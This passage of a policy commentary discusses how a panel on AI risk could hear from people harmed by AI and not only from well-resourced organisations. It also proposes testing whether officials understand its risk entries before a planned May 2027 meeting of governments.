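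If the panel relied on written submissions, it would hear mainly from organisations that could afford to prepare them, and little from groups without lobbyists. It would have to seek out the people harmed by AI and ask them what they think the problem is before it draws up the list of framings.

The panel could easily test whether officials would understand such an entry. According to the UN's page for the *Preliminary Report*, the panel's next annual report will inform a meeting of governments in New York in May 2027. Before then, the panel could give some officials an entry like this one and others an ordinary summary of the same risk, then ask both groups which remaining questions more research could answer.
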